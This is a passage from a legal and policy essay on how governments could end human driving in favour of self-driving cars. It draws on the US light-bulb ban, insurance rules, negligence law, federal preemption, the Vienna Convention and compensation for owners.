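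On 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, the department widened the definition of a general-purpose bulb. Congress had exempted 22 kinds, including candle-shaped and reflector bulbs, and the new definition covered many of them. Manufacturers sued, and the new administration settled. In September 2019 the department withdrew the wider definition. It also argued that the 2017 deadline applied only if the Secretary of Energy had first decided that the standards needed changing. No Secretary had, so in its view nobody had missed the deadline and the backstop didn't apply. Trump told reporters that "what's saved is not worth it", according to AP's *Administration switches off rule for thriftier light bulbs*. Fifteen states sued, as did six environmental, consumer and tenant groups.

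The Biden administration reversed the decision in 2022. The act dated the ban from January 2020, but shops were still full of halogen bulbs. The manufacturers' association asked for a year to adjust. The California Energy Commission wanted immediate enforcement, arguing that each month of delay cost consumers nearly $300 million in lost electricity savings. The department chose to enforce the ban in stages. Retailers had to stop selling the old bulbs in August 2023, sixteen years after Congress acted, as Inside Lighting (2026) reports.

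The rule has so far survived Trump's return to office. He ordered a rollback on his first day, in January 2025, but California Insider's *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs* found that the order had done little to bring the bulbs back and that real change would need Congress. Federal energy law has an anti-backsliding clause that forbids the department to weaken an existing standard. In July 2026 the department announced a proposal to "permanently end" appliance mandates. Shiller (2026), in *DOE Claims To “Permanently End Home Appliance” Standards*, pointed out that the proposal changes how the department will write future standards but does not repeal any existing ones.

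Senate Republicans have since tried to change the statute itself. One bill would remove general-purpose bulbs from federal efficiency regulation, according to a summary by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The committee's chair, Mike Lee, introduced another in August 2026 that would make new standards harder to issue (Portuondo, 2026, *Lee introduces bill to rewrite energy efficiency rules*). It could also allow the repeal of old standards, and the Senate was still considering it in September (Dalban, 2026, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*). Under the existing rules, an even stricter standard takes effect in July 2028 and will apply only to bulbs made or imported after that date.

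The long delay mattered because manufacturers respond to rules they believe will last. In a New York survey that state attorneys general submitted to the department, manufacturers said they would not change their products unless they were highly certain that a requirement would take effect. A carmaker would want at least as much certainty before abandoning the steering wheel, since a car factory costs far more to convert than a bulb line. An anti-backsliding clause can keep a later president from undoing a sales ban, but a later Congress could still undo it.

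The market also moved away from old bulbs during the delay. Incandescent and halogen bulbs made up 33% of sales of ordinary pear-shaped bulbs in 2020, and the industry expected 23% by the third quarter of 2021, when no federal ban was in force. Those figures fit Pearl's idea of law as a clean-up crew fairly well, although the 2012 limits, state rules in California and falling prices all contributed to the shift. Congress also never required anyone to replace a working bulb. Old bulbs burn out within a year or two, so a sales ban removed them from use quickly once it applied. A sales ban would work more slowly for cars, which last much longer.

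A similar law for cars would set a maximum crash rate that a car must meet without a human driver. Ordinary cars would fail because they can't drive themselves, so the law would not have to mention human driving. The exemptions would need to be drafted as carefully as the standard. If a sales ban exempted farm trucks or collectors' cars, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to build family cars that met the legal definition of either.

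### Efficient bulbs in poor neighbourhoods

In *An Incandescent Truth* (2018), Tony Reames, Michael Reiner and Ben Stacey surveyed 130 shops in areas with different levels of poverty across Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit. Shops in the poorest areas were less likely to stock energy-efficient bulbs and charged more for them, and the price difference between old and efficient bulbs was also larger there. Small shops did worse than large ones.

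Both sides of the bulb dispute appealed to the interests of poor households. NRDC's *Trump Administration Defies 2007 Law & Ties Americans to Energy-Wasting Bulbs* argued that leaving old bulbs on sale would especially hurt people in poor areas without large shops, since they would have nothing else to buy. Project 21, a conservative group, told the Department of Energy that a ban would force low-income buyers to pay more. Either could be right in the short run, depending on whether wholesalers restock small shops or leave the shelves bare. The only evidence from a place that had already banned the old bulbs came from California's utilities, which told the department that the state had reported no consumer complaints about availability. This is weak evidence, because few people who can't find a bulb at a local shop complain to the state energy commission.

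Each household had little money at stake. The California Energy Commission calculated that an efficient bulb pays back any extra price in under a year, and consumer groups put the saving at $40 to $90 per bulb over ten years. A car is a far larger purchase, and a poor household could not expect to recover the difference within a year. The Detroit pattern is a warning for a mandate for AI driving, because companies may also be slow to bring robotaxis to poor neighbourhoods, where people would need them most once the law took away their cars.

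### The European version

The European Union phased out inefficient bulbs much faster. A 2009 regulation withdrew the standard 100-watt bulb that September, the 75-watt bulb a year later and the 60-watt bulb in 2011, and removed most of the remaining incandescent bulbs in 2012. Most ordinary halogen bulbs followed in 2018. The rules applied to manufacturers and importers, and shops could sell their existing stock.

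The regulation applied directly in every member state, and no national parliament could cut off its funding each year as Congress did. But some buyers stocked up before each deadline, and a German businessman imported incandescent bulbs and sold them as small electric heaters under the name Heatball. The authorities eventually stopped him. Motorists would have a much stronger incentive to buy early, since they could drive a new car bought just before a sales ban for more than a decade.

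### Why a sales ban keeps old cars running

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that strict pollution limits on new cars could delay the cleaner air they were meant to bring. The limits raise the price of new cars, so some buyers choose used ones, which raises used car prices too. Because a repaired car is then worth more, owners find more repairs worthwhile and scrap fewer old cars. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect.

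In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem found that when a used car's value rises by 10%, the rate at which owners scrap such cars falls by about 7%. They estimated that this effect reduces the petrol savings from US fuel-economy standards by 13 to 16% compared with a simple forecast.

A ban on new human-driven cars could have a larger effect. Suppose it raised used-car prices by 30%, and owners would otherwise scrap 14 million vehicles a year, 5% of 280 million. At the measured rate, scrapping would fall by about 21%, keeping roughly 3 million more old vehicles on the road each year. The number could be higher, because Jacobsen and van Benthem studied ordinary price changes and a ban would remove new human-driven cars from the market. It could be lower if cheap robotaxis reduced demand for used cars. The cars that stayed would be the oldest,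 which lack automatic braking and other aids, so for some years a ban could leave the remaining human drivers in more dangerous cars.

### Use bans, zones, lanes and hours

A use ban applies to cars already on the road, so it avoids the Gruenspecht effect. But it also stops owners from driving cars they have paid for, and they may argue that the government must compensate them. A nationwide ban would also need enough driverless cars for everyone on the first day, and Waymo's whole fleet could not serve even one large city.

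A zone is more realistic and fits the evidence better, because Waymo's record covers particular streets in certain cities. The easiest places to start are those with few entrances. Pearl notes that when cars first appeared, the only notable American bans on them were on the islands of Mount Desert, Maine, and Nantucket, Massachusetts. A modern legislature might begin with an island, a tunnel or a university campus, where it could put parking at the entrance and keep human drivers out without checking every street. An ordinary car owner who visited once a month would lose little, but one who lived inside the zone and commuted out by car would face something close to a full use ban.

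Courts usually review limits on time, place and manner leniently unless they affect speech, so the political risks may be greater than the legal ones. In late 2017 New York City began fining people up to $500 for riding electric bikes on its streets, after residents complained about safety. The riders included many immigrants who delivered restaurant meals for a living. By April 2018 the mayor had given way and allowed the bikes at speeds below 20 miles per hour. Pearl tells the story as a warning against regulating too early, but it also shows the political risk of a safety rule that takes away the tools people need for work. An AI-only zone would keep plumbers and delivery drivers from using their vans there unless the vans were driverless.

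AI-only hours could remove a lot of danger, because drunk driving is concentrated at night. A rule that barred human driving on city streets from midnight to 4 a.m. would not affect most commuters, but it would fall hardest on nurses, cleaners and warehouse staff who travel at those hours, often where buses have stopped running.

AI-only lanes would do less for safety, because people would still drive beside them and Waymo's good record comes from surface streets, which have junctions and pedestrians. The lanes' main attraction would be speed, if driverless cars can follow each other more closely than people can. But human drivers would then face longer queues in the remaining lanes.

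### Tolls and licences

A toll lets people keep driving if they are willing to pay. New York has charged most cars $9 a day at peak times to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025, and in the first year the number of vehicles entering fell by roughly a tenth. Most people who used to drive in still do, even though New York has the best public transport in the country. A toll high enough to end human driving would have to be several times larger, and it would let rich people keep driving and endangering others when poorer people could no longer afford to. That is hard to defend if the toll is meant to improve safety, because paying it doesn't make a driver any less dangerous to pedestrians.

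A stricter driving test is closer to that aim, since it removes the worst drivers first. It would also remove many older people, who may live where no robotaxi operates. And a test can't screen out drunk or distracted driving, because nearly everyone is sober and attentive while taking it. If the legislature wanted licensing to end human driving, it could stop issuing licences to people born after a certain date. Everyone who drives now could continue, and about 2% of drivers would leave the road each year without being replaced. Brookline, Massachusetts, did this for tobacco in 2020, when it barred shops from ever selling it to anyone born in 2000 or later. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 2024. Young people would complain of unequal treatment, but they would not have to give up a car they already owned or stop driving.

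### Insurance

If software causes far fewer injuries than people do, insurers can charge much less to cover it. Pearl cites a survey in which only 20% of respondents would happily let a driverless car drive, no questions asked. Offered an 80% cut in their insurance premium, more than a third said they would be very likely to buy one, and 90% would at least consider it. These purchases were hypothetical, though, and people often say they would buy things that they don't end up buying.

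Premiums for human drivers should stay roughly level at first while premiums for software drop, because a motorist doesn't become more dangerous when the neighbours switch to software. The motorist's expected claims may even fall, since fewer other cars nearby will make mistakes. Premiums for human drivers might rise later if the most careful drivers switch first and leave insurers with the less careful ones, or if a shrinking group of customers has to cover the industry's fixed costs.

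A legislature could also raise human drivers' insurance costs on purpose. California requires a company testing automated cars to carry $5 million of cover, while a private motorist needs only $30,000 for an injury to one person. If the state raised the motorist's minimum close to the company's, injured people would be better protected, but driving would cost much more. About one American driver in seven already has no insurance. A steep rise would probably increase that number, and crash victims would then recover less from the people who hit them.

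### California's Drive My Car Act

California's legislature considered a bill meant to block this kind of pressure for much of 2026. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1315, the Drive My Car Act, on 20 February. According to the California Senate Committee on Insurance's *Drive My Car Act* (2026), the bill barred insurers from charging drivers more because they chose not to use an automated system at Level 3 or above, or rarely used it. Insurers could not refuse cover for the same reasons, or treat manual driving as a risk factor when automation was available. The state could fine an insurer up to $10,000 per violation, and policyholders could sue. Cabaldon worried about "financial coercion". Tesla had replaced its standard driver assistance with a paid subscription, and at least one insurer in another state was offering large discounts to drivers who used their car's automated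 system.

The bill raised problems under Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988. That law makes insurers base car premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, plus other factors that the elected insurance commissioner approves. Use of automated driving isn't among them, so the state's insurance department said that insurers already could not do what the bill forbade. The department also warned that the bill would alter Proposition 103 and that lawsuits were likely. The legislature can amend the proposition only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. Insurers' trade associations objected that the bill would ban a price difference even if later evidence justified it.

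The committee still approved the bill 6–0, but by 13 April Cabaldon had removed the ban. The remaining text would require carmakers to tell the insurance department and insurers about software updates (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *Drive My Car Act*, 2026). The Senate passed that version 38–0 (WeVote Project, *Drive My Car Act*).

The bill changed substantially in the Assembly. The version of 3 June barred carmakers from sending software updates that removed a driver's ability to steer. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Advanced autonomous driving systems* (2026) criticised that version for calling Level 2 systems autonomous, though a person must supervise them constantly. It also noted that the bill might let drivers refuse security updates, and that it was unclear whether the bill covered every company selling cars in California or only those making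 them there. The version of 24 June instead required carmakers to make sure that drivers could switch off the automation wherever they had previously been able to drive by hand, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

That version passed a committee 15–0 on 13 August. GovBuddy's *SB 1315* (2026) records that on 30 August, the day before the deadline for passing bills, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where it could not receive a vote. Both houses adjourned on 1 September and took no further action, according to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026) still listed the bill as in progress in early November, but it died when the session formally ended on 30 November. Cabaldon would have to introduce a new bill in the session that opens on 7 December.

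The June versions dealt with a way to end human driving that has no equivalent for light bulbs. If a car can already drive itself, its maker could remove manual control overnight with a software update, and a government could order the maker to do so. Such an order would end human driving much faster than a sales ban and would cost little to carry out, but owners would lose a function their cars had when they bought them.

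### Liability without a statute

Courts could also end human driving gradually through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. That standard changes with technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Pearl expects that if driverless cars prove much safer, people hurt in crashes will argue that relying on a human driver was itself negligent.

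In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand gave a test that helps to show how far off this is. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. On Waymo's figures for city streets, human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than the software. Over ten miles, then, choosing to drive adds about 0.000031 injury crashes. If the average injury crash does $100,000 of harm, an assumption that is only roughly right, the expected extra harm is:

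3.1 ÷ 1,000,000 × 10 × $100,000 ≈ $3

So driving those ten miles would be negligent only if letting software drive cost less than about $3 extra, including any inconvenience. A robotaxi ride of that length costs several times more than the petrol, and most Americans can't hail one. But for people who own a car that can drive itself, the software costs nothing more per trip once they have paid for it. If that software were as safe as Waymo's, B would be close to zero, and these owners, whom SB 1315 set out to protect, would be the motorists most exposed to negligence claims.

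Even then, the new rule would matter only when a careful driver hit someone, because a careless driver, such as one who ran a red light, is already liable. The injured person would also have to show that software would probably have avoided that particular crash. Most jurors drive, and may be reluctant to call driving itself negligent. The law would change slowly and differently from state to state, and insurers would pass the cost on to every motorist, including many who had never heard of the ruling.

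The argument is further along in medicine. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once software clearly diagnoses better than doctors, using it will become part of that standard. A doctor who then overrules the software and turns out to be wrong will find the decision very hard to defend, while one who follows it will be fairly safe, so doctors will come to approve whatever it produces. In practice, people will stop making diagnoses even though no law forbids it.

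Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau thought this could eventually make medicine worse. Doctors who no longer practise diagnosis would lose the skill to catch the software's mistakes, and hospitals would produce fewer independent human diagnoses for training better software. They proposed changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in the decision. The same concern applies to driving when a system relies on a person to take over, because people who rarely drive become worse at it.

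Later work suggests that the law does not yet put so much pressure on doctors. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that a doctor who gives standard treatment is usually protected even if the software recommended something better, so the law encourages doctors to use software mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged such cases. Doctors looked more reasonable when they accepted the software's advice to give standard care, but they gained no similar benefit from rejecting its advice to depart from standard care. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if software had flagged it. These were short written cases, not trials, but they suggest that jurors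 already judge doctors against what the software found.

Liability is also the easiest of these means for a legislature to undo. If a court ruled that driving a car by hand is negligent in itself, the state could reverse that rule by statute. States can go further and require that a person do the work, as Illinois did in 2025 when it barred companies from offering therapy conducted by AI.

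## Establishing who has the power to act

Illinois could bar AI therapy because states have long regulated the professions under their police power. A state ban on human driving would rest on the same power, but the federal government already regulates how companies build new cars, and federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A mandate from the wrong level of government can fail in court even if nobody disputes the safety evidence.

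### Federal, state and local control of cars

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gives NHTSA the authority to set minimum performance standards for vehicles and their equipment. The standards bind companies that make, import or sell new cars. They don't govern resale or how owners use their cars. Dealers and repair shops may not disable a required safety device, but an owner who removes one at home breaks no federal law. NHTSA can order a recall when a car has a safety defect, but it would struggle to persuade a court that a car is defective because it has a working steering wheel.

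The states control most of what happens after a vehicle is sold. They license drivers, write traffic laws, and regulate insurance, which Congress left to them in 1945. Their courts decide most claims arising from crashes.

Cities have only the powers that their state gives them. In 1982 California's highest court ruled against barriers that Berkeley had built to keep through traffic out of residential streets. The court held that state law gave cities no authority to close a street to some traffic and leave it open to the rest. The legislature then gave cities more freedom to use such barriers. An AI-only zone would also close streets to some traffic, but permission to build barriers doesn't clearly cover a rule about who is driving.

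Some states reserve authority over automated driving for the state government. Alabama's transport department has sole jurisdiction over it, according to Dentons' *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026). Local politics can also stop a rule, as in Minneapolis, where the mayor vetoed a council ordinance on driverless ride services (CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance* (2026)).

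New York's congestion toll involved all three levels of government. The city could not charge drivers until the state legislature authorised the toll, which it did in 2019. The toll also needed federal approval, because federal law restricts tolls on roads built with federal money. In 2025 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, tried to withdraw that approval, and a federal judge blocked him.

| Means | Who could impose it | Main risk over authority |
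|---|---|---|
| Sales ban | Congress, or perhaps a state | Federal vehicle standards override the state's |
| Use ban everywhere | A state, or Congress | Congress can't make state police enforce it |
| AI-only zones, lanes or hours | A state, or a city with its permission | State traffic law overrides the city's |
| Toll on human drivers | A state, or a city with its permission | Federal limits on tolling |
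| Stricter licensing | A state | Congress can pay for it but can't order it |
| Higher insurance minimums | A state | The state's own insurance law |
| Liability | State courts | Federal standards that leave carmakers a choice |

### How federal law overrides a state's

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, either because Congress expressly provided for it or because the two conflict. Under an express clause in the 1966 act, once a federal standard is in effect, a state may set its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

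Suppose a state required every new car sold there to be able to drive itself. NHTSA has no standard for driving software, so the state could argue that the clause leaves it free to act. That argument may not hold for long. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, Duffy announced a national strategy in September 2026 that includes the first federal safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles. Once such standards take effect, a state could no longer set a tougher test for software sold to the public. A state that banned manual controls outright would have a more immediate problem, because carmakers could not comply while the federal brake standard still required a pedal.

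Federal law can also override a state rule that doesn't cover the same ground as a federal standard. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the company was negligent for leaving out an airbag. The federal standard at the time let carmakers choose among several restraints, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim because it would have removed a choice that regulators had deliberately left open. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar suit over a missing shoulder belt because giving carmakers a choice of belt had not been an important federal aim. If NHTSA declared that it wanted human-driven and driverless cars to compete, *Geier* would help carmakers resist both a state sales ban and the negligence claims that Pearl expects.

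California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035 shows how insecure a state sales ban can be. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting emission limits for new cars, but it lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant California a waiver. The EPA granted one in December 2024, and Congress revoked it six months later. The 1966 safety act has no such waiver for any state.

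A state AI mandate for heavy trucks could also fail in court, because courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Iowa barred 65-foot double trailers that most nearby states allowed, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban in 1981, partly because Iowa's safety evidence was weak. A state that required AI operation for heavy trucks would turn away nearly every truck at its border, and it would have less safety evidence to justify this than exists for robotaxis.

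### Berkeley's ban on gas pipes

In 2019 Berkeley became the first American city to forbid gas pipes in most new buildings. The city wanted to cut emissions, and its ordinance did not mention stoves or furnaces. The California Restaurant Association sued under the federal Energy Policy and Conservation Act. When a federal efficiency standard covers an appliance, the act generally blocks state and local regulation "concerning" the appliance's energy efficiency or energy use.

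A district judge dismissed the case in 2021, reasoning that the city had regulated buildings, not appliances. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in April 2023. The act defines energy use as the quantity of energy an appliance consumes where it is used. A gas stove in a building without gas consumes none, so the court held that Berkeley had set the permitted quantity at zero and had "waded into a domain preempted by Congress". It added that cities did not have to maintain or extend the supply of gas to the meter.

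In January 2024 the court refused to rehear the case. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting with several colleagues, argued that "energy use" is a technical term for how much energy a model consumes in standard tests, which is the same wherever the stove is installed. Berkeley agreed to repeal the ordinance that spring, and several other western cities suspended theirs.

Later rulings have reached the opposite result. In March 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan upheld New York City's limits on burning fuel in new buildings, and in July another upheld the state's all-electric building law. Both judges interpreted the act much as Friedland had. Also in July, a judge in Los Angeles, who was bound by the Berkeley decision, upheld a regional rule requiring zero nitrogen oxide emissions from some boilers and water heaters. The challengers in New York appealed, and the state agreed not to enforce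 its law during the appeal.

A city that banned human driving downtown would face the same kind of argument. Carmakers could say that federal standards approve cars with steering wheels, and that the city has reduced the permitted use of those wheels to zero. The city would have a better defence than Berkeley had, because the 1966 act preempts only a competing "standard" for vehicle performance, a narrower category than regulations "concerning" energy use. States and cities have also long restricted where people may drive. But a future Congress could choose broader wording. A clause overriding every state law "related to" automated vehicles, for example, might catch an AI-only zone even if Congress never considered such zones.

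### What Congress can do itself

Congress could probably ban human driving directly. Its power over interstate commerce covers the roads and the vehicles on them, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld its power to ban growing marijuana at home for personal use. But under the anti-commandeering principle, Congress may not order the states to carry out a federal programme. The Court applied that principle in *Printz v. United States* (1997) to strike down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers, and again in 2018 to strike down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting.

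Congress couldn't order state licensing offices to stop issuing licences, or order state police to enforce a ban on human driving. It would have to use federal officers, and there is no federal traffic police. Congress usually gets round this limit by attaching conditions to federal funding. In 1984 it threatened to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court approved because the threat was mild, amounting to less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. In 2012 the Court found that threatening all of a state's Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of a typical state budget, was coercion. A federal offer to states that end human driving would have to fall somewhere between those figures.

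States can also take the money and barely enforce the condition attached to it. After Congress tied highway funds to a 55 mph speed limit in 1974, Montana fined daytime speeders $5 for wasting energy. A state whose voters disliked a driving ban could enforce it just as weakly.

### Agencies without clear authority

A president who could not get a sales ban through Congress might ask NHTSA to impose one by setting a crash-rate limit that only software could meet.

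*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) makes a crash limit that no human-driven car could meet very hard to defend. The EPA had set emission limits that no coal plant could meet by running more cleanly, so owners would have had to shift production to gas, wind or solar. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political importance. The crash limit would likewise be presented as an improvement to a product but would in effect replace it. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 refers to the performance of vehicles, but an ordinary car's crash rate depends mostly on its driver.

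*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) further weakens NHTSA's position. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They now interpret such statutes themselves, so NHTSA could not count on deference to its view of what "performance" covers. Its authority to require software that assists a driver is stronger, because in 1983 the Supreme Court treated automatic seat belts and airbags as a proper subject for NHTSA standards.

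Congress can also take power away from an agency. In the early 1970s NHTSA's rules led carmakers to build 1974 models that would not start until the front-seat occupants buckled up. Motorists hated the device, and within a year Congress had barred the agency from requiring it. If Congress acted that quickly over seat belts, an agency rule against driving would not survive long, even if a court upheld it.

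### Laws that require a human

Legislators have been far more active in trying to require human operators than in trying to require AI. Colorado's House Bill 26-1286 would have required a person with a commercial driver's licence to ride in any self-driving commercial truck, monitor it and intervene if necessary. The rule would have covered vehicles over 26,001 pounds, according to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026). Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence, and the requirement would have expired in September 2031 after a safety review by the state patrol, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

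The bill did not become law, though the legislature's summary still describes it "as enacted". The House passed it 59–4 and the Senate 27–8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026. Both margins were above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the session had already ended. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Polis argued the bill would keep out technology that could make roads safer, and the Miami Herald adds that his office had suggested a narrower requirement. Polis had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Term limits prevent him from running again, so the sponsors can try again under a new governor in 2027.

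The review clause was flawed because, with a person aboard every truck, the state patrol would have had no Colorado record of trucks running unoccupied, which it needed for comparison.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, backed the 2025 bill, citing highway safety and drivers' jobs (Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025)). The industry's main argument is also safety. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told Colorado senators that requiring an observer would keep the technology's benefits out of the state. Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argues in *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) that software can't drive drunk, drowsy or distracted, and cites the Swiss Re study of Waymo. That study covers robotaxis, most of them on city streets, and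 doesn't show how an 80,000-pound truck performs on a mountain freeway. The unions have no better data for their claim that driverless trucks are dangerous. Colorado's transport department and state patrol both testified against the bill (Colorado General Assembly hearing record, 2026).

Reason Foundation also notes that the Colorado bill followed two California bills that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and that no state had a statutory ban on driverless trucks in March 2026. The unions have had more success stopping bills that would allow AI operation. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that by May 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had blocked such bills in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. An Illinois bill was also stalled in November while lawmakers weighed a pilot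 programme and ride-hailing drivers warned of lost jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*). In August, the Teamsters in California sued the state's motor vehicle department over its new rules for driverless trucks, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

Twenty-six states allowed full driverless deployment in April 2026 (MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026)). The other states would have to legalise AI operation before they could require it. The Teamsters want human operators and a right for communities to set their own rules, but a city with that right could ban human driving.

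### The SELF DRIVE Act and the trucking bill

The industry would prefer one national rule. In January 2026 Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to automated vehicle safety (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). The February text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would bar companies from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case, meaning a set of claims, backed by arguments and evidence, that the system is safe. It would also prevent federal standards from requiring manual controls in a vehicle built to be driven only by software, provided that passengers could order it to stop safely and then get out.

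The bill would also preempt state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Tesla and Honda praised the bill for creating a national framework (Briceno, 2026). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would end companies' accountability to states and cities and let them deploy without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. The February text partly supports that objection, since a manufacturer would write its own safety case and give it to NHTSA only on request.

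These provisions would not restrict human driving, but the bill would affect a later mandate. Companies would have to report every quarter how many miles their software had driven, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. A state could still write traffic rules, because the software would have to obey them. But if a state allowed only software that passed the state's own test, it would be regulating how automated vehicles perform, and the federal law would probably override that requirement.

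A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12–11 on 10 February, after Dingell withdrew her sponsorship (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). The full committee had still not agreed on it in June, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026)). Its supporters hoped to attach it to the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that another House committee had approved 62–2 in May.

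Despite their article's title, Peters and colleagues describe only that committee vote. The transport bill has its own rules for driverless trucks. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring proof that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one, which is closer to what a mandate would need than the SELF DRIVE Act's general test of safety. But the bill would also require a person aboard any automated truck carrying hazardous materials, any vehicle carrying mainly children, and any truck at Level 3. Congress was therefore preparing to require a human where a crash could do the most harm, and a state that wanted software alone to move those loads would conflict with federal law.

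The House chair put off a floor vote on the transport bill until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). The bill was still pending on 18 November, after Democrats had won the House. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

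### The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic

Outside the United States, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic complicates the question. It binds more than 80 countries, including most of Europe, to common traffic rules. Under Article 8, "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted driving systems that the driver can override or switch off, but still required a human driver.

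In July 2022 a new Article 34 *bis* removed that obstacle. A vehicle now counts as having a driver while it uses an automated system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on how such vehicles operate. A country therefore needs both before it can require AI operation. It may soon borrow the technical rules from a global regulation for automated driving, which the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved on 24 June 2026 with American, Chinese and EU support, according to Covington (2026). The regulation would have no force in the United States until NHTSA completed its own rulemaking.

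The amendment lets software replace the driver, but Article 3 still requires countries to admit foreign cars that meet the convention's technical conditions and whose drivers hold a valid permit. A French ban on driving by residents probably wouldn't breach the convention, but turning back a Belgian family at the border because a parent was driving very likely would. France could exempt visitors, but then the most dangerous vehicles left on its roads would be the foreign ones, and some residents would try to register their cars abroad.

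An AI-only zone would cause less trouble, because a country could defend it as a local traffic rule. Several European cities already have rules of this kind that keep older diesel cars, including foreign ones, out of their centres.

The new article also applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets. If France required AI operation and Belgium had no law on it, a French car without a steering wheel would have no legal driver once it entered Belgium. Neighbouring countries would have to agree on rules before either imposed a mandate, or their residents would be unable to take their own cars abroad. A country that failed to get such an agreement could leave the convention on a year's notice, but its motorists would lose their rights under it in other countries. EU law would still require members to recognise each other's driving licences.

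The United States never joined the Vienna Convention but belongs to an older one, signed in Geneva in 1949, which also requires a driver. The Geneva convention lets visitors with a licence from another member country drive on American roads for up to a year. Congress could override that provision with a later statute, but a state could not, so a tourist fined under a state ban on human driving could argue that the treaty protected them.

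## Working out when owners must be compensated

A state with clear authority to ban human driving could still owe money to people whose cars the ban made useless. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Supreme Court has applied that rule to the states since 1897. The clause rarely blocks a law because, as the Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), judges have no basis for stopping a measure when the owner can sue for payment afterwards. If car owners won, the ban would stay in force and the state would have to compensate them.

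Buying all of the country's 280 million vehicles would cost about $2.5 trillion if they were worth $9,000 each on average. No American court has ruled on a general ban on driving cars that people already own, so lawyers must rely on cases about other property, including beer, cedar trees, eagle feathers, raisins and gun accessories. Those precedents mostly favour the government, provided it does not take possession of the cars.

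### How a court works through a claim

A court begins by asking whether the claimant had a property right that the new rule infringes. People buy things subject to the law in force at the time. A factory owner never had a right to poison the neighbours' well, for example, so a state that forbids it takes no property from the owner.

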